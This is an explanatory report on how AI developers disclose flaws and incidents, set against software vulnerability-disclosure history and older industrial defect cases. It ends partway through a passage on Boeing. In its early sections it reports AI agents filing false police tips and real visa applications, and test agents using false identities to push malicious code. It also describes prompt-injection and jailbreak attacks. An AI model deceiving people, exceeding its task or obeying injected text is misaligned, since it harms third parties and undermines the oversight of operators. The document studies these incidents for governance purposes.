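# Disclosure of AI flaws by developers, before release and after harm

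## What do disclosure, flaw and incident mean for software and for AI?

Disclosing a flaw means telling people about a weakness in a product that they did not know about, or about harm the product has already done. Over several decades, software makers and the independent researchers who test their products have developed a routine for this, with names for the steps and the parties. AI companies borrowed much of that vocabulary, but it fits them imperfectly because an AI model can do damage even when nobody is attacking it.

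Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model's abilities and risks, and the tests the company ran before deployment. According to VentureBeat, simulated attacks took over the model's browser agent, which reads and clicks through web pages for a user, in 31.5% of attempts with safeguards off and 0.5% with them on.

On 18 July 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published an account two days later, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

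Both accounts came from the developer. The browser weakness is an ongoing condition of the model, while the false tip was an event with a date and a recipient. Much of the vocabulary depends on that difference.

### Flaws, hazards and incidents

"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI problems and designed their own in *FLARE-AI*. They define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy, written or unwritten, on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist before any harm occurs and without anyone intending harm.

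A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident is a real-world event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Longpre and colleagues define hazard and vulnerability in the same words and distinguish them by who uses them, with safety engineers using "hazard" and security professionals using "vulnerability". It is still useful to mention the attacker when defining a vulnerability, because a flaw that no one can trigger on purpose may also hurt people.

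A product can be hazardous while working exactly as its maker intended. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards. The monitor's machine-written entry on the release, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), notes that nobody had yet reported harm from the deployment, but that the model could cause serious harm.

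On 16 October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) and the cyber-defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. As summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident, a new term, occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge of it. The agencies also define a corresponding control near miss, near miss being an old term from industrial safety for an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident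 Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "SI control incident" because a recent executive order tells them to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Three invented events show where the boundaries run.

A tester might hide instructions in white text on the white background of a hotel's web page, and find that a travel-booking assistant that reads the page will send its user's passport number to any address she chooses. The assistant has a flaw, which is also a vulnerability because an attacker could exploit it. The flaw is a hazard too, but if she has tried this only on her own account, no incident has occurred. If a thief does the same to a customer, that is an incident, but not a control incident, because an adversary directed the assistant.

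Suppose a hospital chatbot confuses two units and recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, but a pharmacist notices and rejects the dose. The error is a flaw and a hazard, but hardly a vulnerability unless someone learns to trigger it at will. The event is a near miss in the ordinary sense because the pharmacist caught the error. The federal term for control near misses does not apply, because the chatbot did its task badly but did not act outside it. If the patient had taken the drug and fallen ill, the event would have been an incident.

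In the last example, a purchasing agent is told to compare prices for laboratory freezers, and it orders one on the company's card. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* uses nearly the same example, with an agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. This is an incident because the company lost money and the agent overstepped its task without anyone telling it to. If the sum is significant, it is also a control incident. The agencies include unauthorised financial transactions among their own examples. If a supervisor had closed the session just before the agent reached the checkout, most people would call it a near miss.

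### Jailbreaks and uninstructed agents

A jailbreak is an input that someone deliberately creates to make a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. An agent that crosses a limit without being told to may produce the same headline, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, but in that case nobody has tried to make it misbehave.

Hoefer's example involves the US State Department. Anthropic had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live government website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. No one had hacked the model or given it a malicious instruction.

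A useful disclosure has to contain different information for a jailbreak than for an action the agent took without being instructed to. Other people can often reproduce a jailbreak by typing the same input, so the input is the evidence, but publishing it carelessly also lets attackers use it. An uninstructed action may leave no such input to publish or withhold. The developer has to reconstruct which instructions the agent had, which limits were in force and what the agent encountered during the task.

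Incomplete instructions can make an incident hard to classify. Anthropic had asked Haiku to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH quotes the company admitting that these instructions did not rule out sending forms. Control incident still seems the better label, because the federal definition covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones, and few operators would think they had to tell a test agent not to make up evidence in a murder case. A strict reader could argue that the model followed its instructions. The label also requires counting a tip that went to spam as "significant", which is largely a matter of judgement.

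An action that an AI agent takes without instruction can count as an incident even if it hurts no one. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. Eurasia Review reports that investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often ordinary products do this.

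The agencies do not count an AI agent's action as a control incident if it was instructed, even by an adversary. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, an attack in which an adversary plants text that a model reads and obeys. An executive of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for the organisations harmed. That is a fair point about victims, who lose a deleted database whoever gave the instruction. The exclusion makes more sense for anyone trying to prevent a repetition, because blocking an attacker takes different work from restraining an agent.

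NIST had sketched a similar division earlier in the year. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from their misuse or malfunction. Jailbreaks can fall into both. The slides list adversarial inputs as attacks, but they list a criminal getting a model's help to make a bioweapon as misuse, and he may well have used a jailbreak to get that help. NIST has still kept the division. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part of its revised incident guidance for cybersecurity incidents and a possible second part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

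### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

When an outsider finds a vulnerability in software, the usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and the vulnerability is made public after a fix or an agreed delay. People used to call this responsible disclosure, which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 mainly covers how makers should receive outside reports and publish information about vulnerabilities and their remedies. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how the company should handle a report internally.

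Besides the finder and the maker, disclosure involves the users, who bear the risk and generally hear about the flaw last, and sometimes a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It can step in when a maker does not answer, or when one vulnerability affects many makers' products and somebody has to get them all to agree on the same disclosure date. Longpre and colleagues found that CERT/CC takes vulnerability reports about any company's systems and lets the reporter stay anonymous, whereas Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each take reports only about their own systems.

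The travel assistant will serve to show the steps.

*Discovery.* The tester notices that the assistant followed instructions on a web page. She repeats the test without accessing anyone else's data, and records the exact wording and the product version.

*Private report.* She writes to the address or fills in the form that the travel company provides for security reports. She describes what she did, what happened and what an attacker could gain from it. The company acknowledges receipt.

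*Triage.* Staff at the company try to reproduce the result, judge how serious it is and decide who has to act. This can be complicated for an AI product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, while most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. If the travel company rents its model from another developer, it may have to pass the report on, so more people will know about the flaw while it is still secret.

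To *fix* the flaw, the company changes the product so that the attack no longer works, or works much less often. In ordinary software this usually means a patch to the code. For the assistant it might mean a filter on incoming text, a rule that a person must approve any message containing passport data, or further training of the model. The tester often checks the result.

An *embargo* is the period during which the people who know about a flaw keep it from the public. It begins with the private report and continues during triage and repair. An embargo avoids giving attackers instructions before a fix exists, but it also keeps users from protecting themselves, for instance by giving up the assistant for a month. Finders and makers have long disagreed about how many days are reasonable. Some finders refuse any embargo and publish everything at once, which is called full disclosure.

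*Publication.* The company, the tester or both issue an advisory that identifies the affected product, the danger and what users should do. A vulnerability in conventional software often also gets a number in the public catalogue CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one.

The arrangement depends on someone outside the company who has found the flaw and can publish it if the company stalls, and on the company knowing this. In both of Anthropic's cases, the company found, reported and triaged the flaw internally, and no outsider had set a deadline for publishing it.

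### When, to whom and under what obligation

Arguments about disclosure often fail to separate when a company disclosed, whom it told, and whether it complied with the law. For example, a company may tell the regulator early without telling the public, or tell everyone late without breaking the law.

| Question | Possible answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When? | Before release; on discovery; after harm | OpenAI announced limits on Astra's cyber capabilities before releasing the model |
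| To whom? | The affected party; other developers; a regulator; the public | Anthropic told the Philadelphia police, the White House and the public about the false tip |
| Voluntary or required? | The developer's own choice; a duty in law | US agencies invite reports of control near misses; separate legal duties cover some cybersecurity incidents |

The timing of a disclosure can be measured against a product's release, the day an event happened, or the day the developer noticed it. OpenAI disclosed before release when it said, in the days before Astra's launch, that only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Philadelphia police called a two-month delay in detection and reporting unacceptable. In that case, 81 days passed between the tip and the call to the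 department, and Anthropic did not know about the event for 72 of them. A rule that developers must immediately report whatever they discover would have shortened the wait by nine days at most. The other 72 days resulted from a failure of monitoring, which a disclosure rule alone cannot fix.

Who is told about a flaw can matter as much as when they are told. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after another company claimed that it could jailbreak Mythos, an administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", LBC reported. If that is right, officials acted on the claim while the only company able to repair the flaw had no written description of it. Under coordinated disclosure, Anthropic would have received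 the details first.

A developer can tell the authorities about a problem through either information sharing or incident reporting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. A developer that warns its competitors about a new kind of attack has therefore shared information but has not reported an incident.

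Official statements can make disclosure sound more obligatory than it is. In October 2026, Hoefer writes, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after that appointment are voluntary. The agencies ask organisations to meet any existing legal duties, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and separately to volunteer information on control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If an agent breaks into another company's server, its developer could therefore be legally required to report the intrusion but only invited to explain why the agent did it.

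## When should a software flaw be made public?

Software makers and the people who find flaws in their products have argued for more than thirty years about how long a flaw should be kept secret. Most of the profession settled on coordinated disclosure with a fixed deadline, after which the finder publishes even if the maker has no fix. In November 2026 two prominent finders, Google and Anthropic, announced much shorter delays, because AI models had begun to find flaws faster than people could repair them.

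### From private reports to fixed deadlines

In the early 1990s, someone who found a security flaw in software could report it to the maker or to CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon. CERT/CC generally published nothing until the maker had a fix. A maker that ignored the report therefore got no bad publicity, and its customers kept using the product without knowing about the flaw. Frustrated finders began posting their discoveries on mailing lists, especially Bugtraq, which opened in 1993 and carried full technical details, often with working attack code.

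Supporters of full disclosure assumed that criminals might already know about a flaw, in which case secrecy kept only the victims from learning about it. An administrator who read about the flaw on Bugtraq could switch off the faulty service the same day. Publicity also gave software makers a reason to spend money on repairs, which private letters had not done.

Software makers objected that few attackers could have found these flaws on their own, and that most users could do nothing until a fix existed. Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre made this case in an October 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, after a summer of destructive internet worms. He blamed finders for publishing the attack methods that the worms used. But Microsoft had released a fix about a month before Code Red, the best known of the worms, began to spread, and many administrators had not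 installed it. Code Red is therefore poor evidence against publishing before a fix exists, though it does suggest that published details remain dangerous after a fix is released.

By then CERT/CC had moved towards a compromise. In October 2000 it announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not the maker had a fix. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), Evans, Grosse and colleagues on Google's security staff complained that some makers invoked "responsible" disclosure to put off repairs for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for a critical flaw in widely used software.

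Google created Project Zero, a team of analysts, in 2014 to look for the secret flaws that criminals and intelligence agencies exploit, according to Security Magazine. The team gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's planned fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Tech Brew recalled the quarrel in 2026, when Anthropic's 90-day deadlines were in the news. Waiting two more days would probably have been better for Windows users, but a deadline loses its force if any maker can extend it by asking. In February 2015 Project Zero introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for makers with a fix nearly ready.

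The team has since changed its rule several times for when to publish the details of a flaw that the maker has already fixed. At first it could publish as soon as the fix was out, so the details could become public sooner if the maker worked quickly. From 2020 the team waited until day 90, even if the maker had needed only 20 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Project Zero Tests New Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Willis (2021), writing for Project Zero, then announced a wait of 30 days after any fix that met the deadline, so that users had time to install it. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the details of a flaw fixed on day 47 would be published on day 77.

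By 2025 Project Zero was worried about a delay that comes before users are offered a fix. One company may have repaired its code while companies that use that code in their own products have not yet passed the repair on. Willis (2025) calls this the "upstream patch gap". Project Zero began to announce, within a week of each report, which product was affected, without describing the flaw. In Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier liked the extra pressure on makers but pointed out that Google isn't neutral, since it gains when customers lose confidence in a competitor's product.

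Governments have since written coordinated disclosure into their rules. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists requirements for US civilian agencies, makers of medical devices and software sold in the European Union. Coordinated disclosure settles who should be told about a flaw first, but not how long to wait before telling everyone else.

### A model of the best delay

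*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) is the standard economic treatment. In its model, a social planner, such as CERT/CC, chooses a protected period during which the flaw stays secret. The software's maker knows how long this period is and decides when to release a fix.

A fix for a software flaw costs more to produce the sooner it is due. Society wants to minimise the sum of this cost and customers' losses from attacks. The maker gives less weight to customers' losses because it bears only part of them, through lost sales and reputation, so it will normally release the fix later than society would like if left alone. Shortening the protected period, during which the flaw is kept secret, increases customers' losses if the maker is late, and so gives it a reason to hurry. If the period is too short, however, the flaw becomes public before customers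 have a fix.

The planner should therefore allow less time before publication than the maker wants, and sometimes the best policy results in the flaw and its fix being released at the same time. Arora and colleagues also considered the objection that hurried fixes are bad, and showed that a longer protected period does not always produce a better fix. The planner can shorten the period further when some users can protect themselves without a fix.

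A hypothetical example shows how the best delay before publication can change. Suppose an unfixed flaw does 100 units of harm each month that attackers know about it. Publishing the flaw tells every attacker, but it also lets half the users switch off the affected feature, so the unfixed flaw then does 50 units of harm a month. The maker releases a fix at the deadline, or later if its engineers need more time, and the fix ends all harm.

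While the flaw is secret, attackers may find it at the start of any month. If the chance of this is 5% each month, the probability that they know about the flaw is 5% in the first month, just under 10% in the second and about 14% in the third. If a fix takes three months, a three-month deadline gives an expected harm of 5 + 10 + 14 = 29 units. Publishing after one month gives 5 + 50 + 50 = 105 units.

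| Fastest possible fix | Monthly chance that attackers find the flaw | Publish at once | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 150 | 105 | 65 | 29 | 3 months |
| 3 months | 40% | 150 | 140 | 154 | 182 | 1 month |
| 1 month | 5% | 50 | 5 | 15 | 29 | 1 month |
| 1 month | 40% | 50 | 40 | 104 | 182 | 1 month |

Giving the maker three months to fix a flaw wastes time if it can finish in one. If it needs all three, the right time to disclose depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves. The finder should wait for the fix if attackers seldom find flaws. But if they have a 40% chance each month, they will more likely than not know about the flaw by the end of the second month, and users are better off hearing about it before the fix is ready.

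That last conclusion depends on users being able to act on the news. If nobody can switch off the feature, a public month adds the full 100 units, and the totals for the slow fix at 40% become 300, 240, 204 and 182, so three months is again the best delay. A short deadline is much better suited to a flaw in an optional web server module, which the owner can disable, than to one in a pacemaker.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a later paper, reaches a similar result by considering the attacker. It models a game between software makers, users and a hacker, in which the makers disclose a flaw themselves by releasing an update. Disclosure can be the best policy in this game only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. AI models matter to this argument mainly because they make searching easier.

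### What the evidence shows about makers and attackers

The timing model of Arora, Telang and Xu assumes that software makers fix flaws faster once they are public. Arora and three co-authors tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Open-source projects released fixes faster than commercial makers, and both responded faster to severe flaws. The records date from the early 2000s, when few makers had staff ready to handle reports, so the effect may be smaller today.

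In *Impact of patches and software vulnerability information on frequency of security attacks* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang compared attacks on flaws that were secret, published without a fix, or published with one. They used honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attempts to break into them. Flaws with a published fix attracted the most attacks on average. When a maker released a fix for a flaw that nobody had known about, attacks jumped and then declined, probably because a fix shows attackers which code was faulty and they can attack anyone who has not installed it. Honeypots mostly catch indiscriminate attacks, so the study provides little evidence about spies who save a secret flaw for one target.

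Project Zero's own record is evidence for deadlines. In early 2020 the team said that makers had met its 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported, and that they were repairing serious flaws much faster than before. Project Zero therefore seldom had to publish an unfixed flaw, though it sometimes did, as with one in Microsoft's Edge browser in 2018. The percentage has no comparison group, and it describes reports by some of the best-equipped analysts, sent mostly to makers with large security teams. A volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings may not respond to a deadline in the same way.

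### When models find flaws faster than people fix them

Reports of software flaws rose sharply in 2026. Vulnerability reports on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of people filing them more than doubled, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models, but added that maintainers were using similar tools to write fixes. Silvanovich of Project Zero writes in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

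Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on what happens to such findings. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by the company's account had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of making the model generally available, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws in their own and shared software before attackers had a comparable tool. According to The AI Track's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Preview With Technical Security Findings From Project Glasswing*, more than 99% of the flaws had no fix at the time, so the company could describe very few of them. It promised to publish the rest within 135 days of reporting them.

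Outsiders had to take a claim of thousands of undisclosed flaws largely on trust. As a partial remedy, Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a hash for each finding, a short string computed from the finding's text. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the finding has not changed since the company listed it.

Restricting the model also restricted who knew about the flaws. Partners had asked for confidentiality agreements at first, an Anthropic spokeswoman said, and the company later loosened them so that key information could be shared more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme excluded most financial supervisors. Banks outside the programme could have been running the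 same faulty software as those inside it.

The restriction was meant to allow time for repairs, but repairs have been slow. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 97, according to The Decoder. On 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard showed 5,087 reports to 680 projects and 629 fixes. Between those dates, maintainers received between six and seven new reports for every fix they released. There is also a backlog of flaws awaiting review before they reach maintainers. Claude models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 6,009.

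In a critical analysis, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed in the public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* compares that number with all the candidate flaws, which makes the result look worse than it should, since most of them haven't been checked. It is about 4% of the validated flaws that Anthropic had sent to maintainers. Anthropic counts every fix it knows of, so part of the gap between its count and Garrity's may come from the difference in method. Garrity also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries in the ledger, and asked how these fit with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. Anthropic's definition only partly answers this: it counts a real flaw as valid even if someone else has already reported it, but maintainers still have to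 read the duplicate reports.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He analysed 34, judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. In May, Anthropic had put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, and several maintainers had asked it to slow down. Two weeks is well within any deadline, but reports wait in a queue. A maintainer who receives forty reports and can deal with four a month will need ten months, and a deadline can shorten that only if it brings more people or better tools.

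### Several finders during one embargo

An embargo binds only the people who have agreed to it. That mattered less when someone who found a flaw could expect to be the only one who knew about it. In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported that an online shop let customers complete purchases without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes this case and an experiment in which Anand gave a language model the code changes from a security fix for React, a popular web framework, and had a working attack in half an hour, a task that used to take experienced engineers days.

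Google sees the same pattern in its bug-reward programme. In November 2026, its *Expanding Transparency* put duplicate reports at 15 times the 2023 level. Some of that increase may come from more people entering the programme, but duplicates are what one would expect if many finders use similar models to search the same code.

The clearest failure of an embargo involved the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had negotiated a five-day embargo on a flaw called Dirty Frag so that the organisations that distribute Linux could prepare fixes together. Kim kept to the agreement, but other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours. No distributor had a fix ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

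Small risks add up when there are many finders. If ten people besides the reporter know about a flaw, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking or exploiting it in a given month, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. That is the difference between the first and second rows of the table above, and it shortens the best delay for a slow fix from three months to one.

### New deadlines for AI finders

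OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for disclosing flaws that their models find in other people's software, and the rules differ most on timing. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the timeline open by default. The company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix and require closer work with maintainers. It kept the right to publish when it judged this to be in the public interest. An open timeline eases the pressure on overloaded maintainers, but it also brings back the situation of the early 1990s, when a software maker could ignore a report and did not know whether anyone would ever publish it.

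Anthropic, by contrast, has shortened its original 90-day wait. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets it at 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for all others. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the company's two reasons: models can now help to write fixes, and different models increasingly find the same bugs. The second reason is stronger, given what happened to Dirty Frag. The first is true of writing code, but a maintainer still has to check that the fix works and breaks nothing else.

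The full rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. It also promises to have a person check its reports in general, to include a candidate fix where it can, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix is out before publishing full technical details.

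Project Zero has dropped that last wait. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so holding back the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Since 13 November 2026 the team has published on day 90 whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. It is the same for every severity, because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. But severity does affect how much harm they can do with it, and the best delay depends on both the likelihood and the harm, especially for a maintainer who has to choose what to repair first.

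The makers that Project Zero consulted also raised this problem of priorities, warning that a strict deadline would push Project Zero's reports ahead of worse flaws reported by others. They warned too that a maker who could not meet the deadline might stop trying, and feared that shortening the deadline immediately would give attackers a supply of unfixed flaws. Project Zero chose to shorten it in stages. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins was not persuaded and predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up".

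Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its longer deadline. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication and 168 more due the following month. By November, Anthropic was giving maintainers an extra 30 days on serious flaws that had run past the limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The extension may well protect users whose software has no fix yet. But it also gives maintainers reason to think the date can move, which Project Zero's fixed schedule is meant to prevent.

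## What happened when earlier industries kept known defects to themselves?

A disclosure deadline works in software because someone outside the company knows about the flaw and can publish it. Patients, drivers and airline passengers have rarely had that knowledge. Each of them sees at most one accident, while the manufacturer has the design records and hears from its other customers. The makers of a radiation machine, a small car and an airliner all had evidence of a dangerous defect months or years before the public did, and people died in the meantime.

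### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. Earlier machines had interlocks, hardware devices that block the beam if a part is out of place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. It installed eleven of the machines, five in the US and six in Canada.

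Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of the effects. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together their account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The first patient, at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said that was impossible. She lost a breast and the use of one arm. The clinic's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal treatment is about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, and three days later the company's engineers told him it could not.

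Seven weeks after that accident, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, badly burned a patient's hip. AECL sent an engineer, could not reproduce the fault, and blamed a small switch. It told hospitals that its modified machines were safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In its August letter to American users, AECL asked them to check the position of one part by eye, without mentioning that anyone had been hurt.

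In January 1986, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked AECL whether its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could have caused a striped burn on a patient's hip. AECL answered that it could not, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then AECL had known for months about an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and a patient injured in Georgia had sued. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said AECL staff told him they knew of no overexposures. A second Tyler patient received an overdose on 11 April and died three weeks later.

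Hager and the machine's operator then found the cause themselves. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if she finished the correction within that time, part of the software did not register it. Once Hager could produce the error at will, AECL reproduced it and measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

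AECL reported the accident to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 15 April 1986, but the agency had already heard about it from the Texas health department. That day the company also sent hospitals a letter telling them to take the cap off the "cursor up" key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and made AECL write another.

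Telling the hospitals did not prevent the sixth overdose. In January 1987 a different software error gave a second patient at Yakima an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A counter in the software could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped a safety check whenever the counter was at zero. An AECL manager said that changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this overdose, but nobody had installed them yet. The American and Canadian authorities only then had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment until it had added hardware protection.

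US law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, even though hospitals usually saw the injuries first. Government auditors found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress extended the reporting duty to health-care facilities in 1990.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002 an engineer at General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a jolt could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash.

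GM recalled the cars in 2014. It hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney whose law firm already worked for GM, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected 41 million documents. Valukas reported the findings in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) and summarised them for the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014).

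Engineers had known about the stalling since the first cars went into production. Those who investigated the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags would fail too. In December 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that they advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. The following year the engineer who had approved the ignition switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number. Later investigators therefore could not understand why cars from 2008 onwards had far fewer airbag failures than earlier cars with apparently the same switch.

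GM staff noticed the airbag failures in 2007. That year, a Wisconsin state trooper linked them to the ignition switch after a crash that killed two teenagers. By 2011, according to the Valukas report, people at GM knew that the switch might be to blame, and the company's outside lawyers had warned that a jury might award punitive damages for the delay. An engineer told GM's investigators that he had never changed the switch. In 2013, an expert working for the family of a woman killed in Georgia took apart switches from different years and found that they differed. GM took another ten months to begin the recall, which covered about 2.6 million cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

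When the report came out, Insurance Journal (2014) put the death toll at at least 13, while lawyers suing the company put it close to 60, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM's original figure covered only frontal crashes in which the airbags had failed, so it left out people who died because a stalled car was hard to steer.

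GM dismissed 15 employees and in 2015 agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case. Congress tripled the maximum civil penalty for vehicle-safety violations, to $105 million, and created rewards for whistleblowers in the car industry.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single external sensor, although the aircraft had two of that type.

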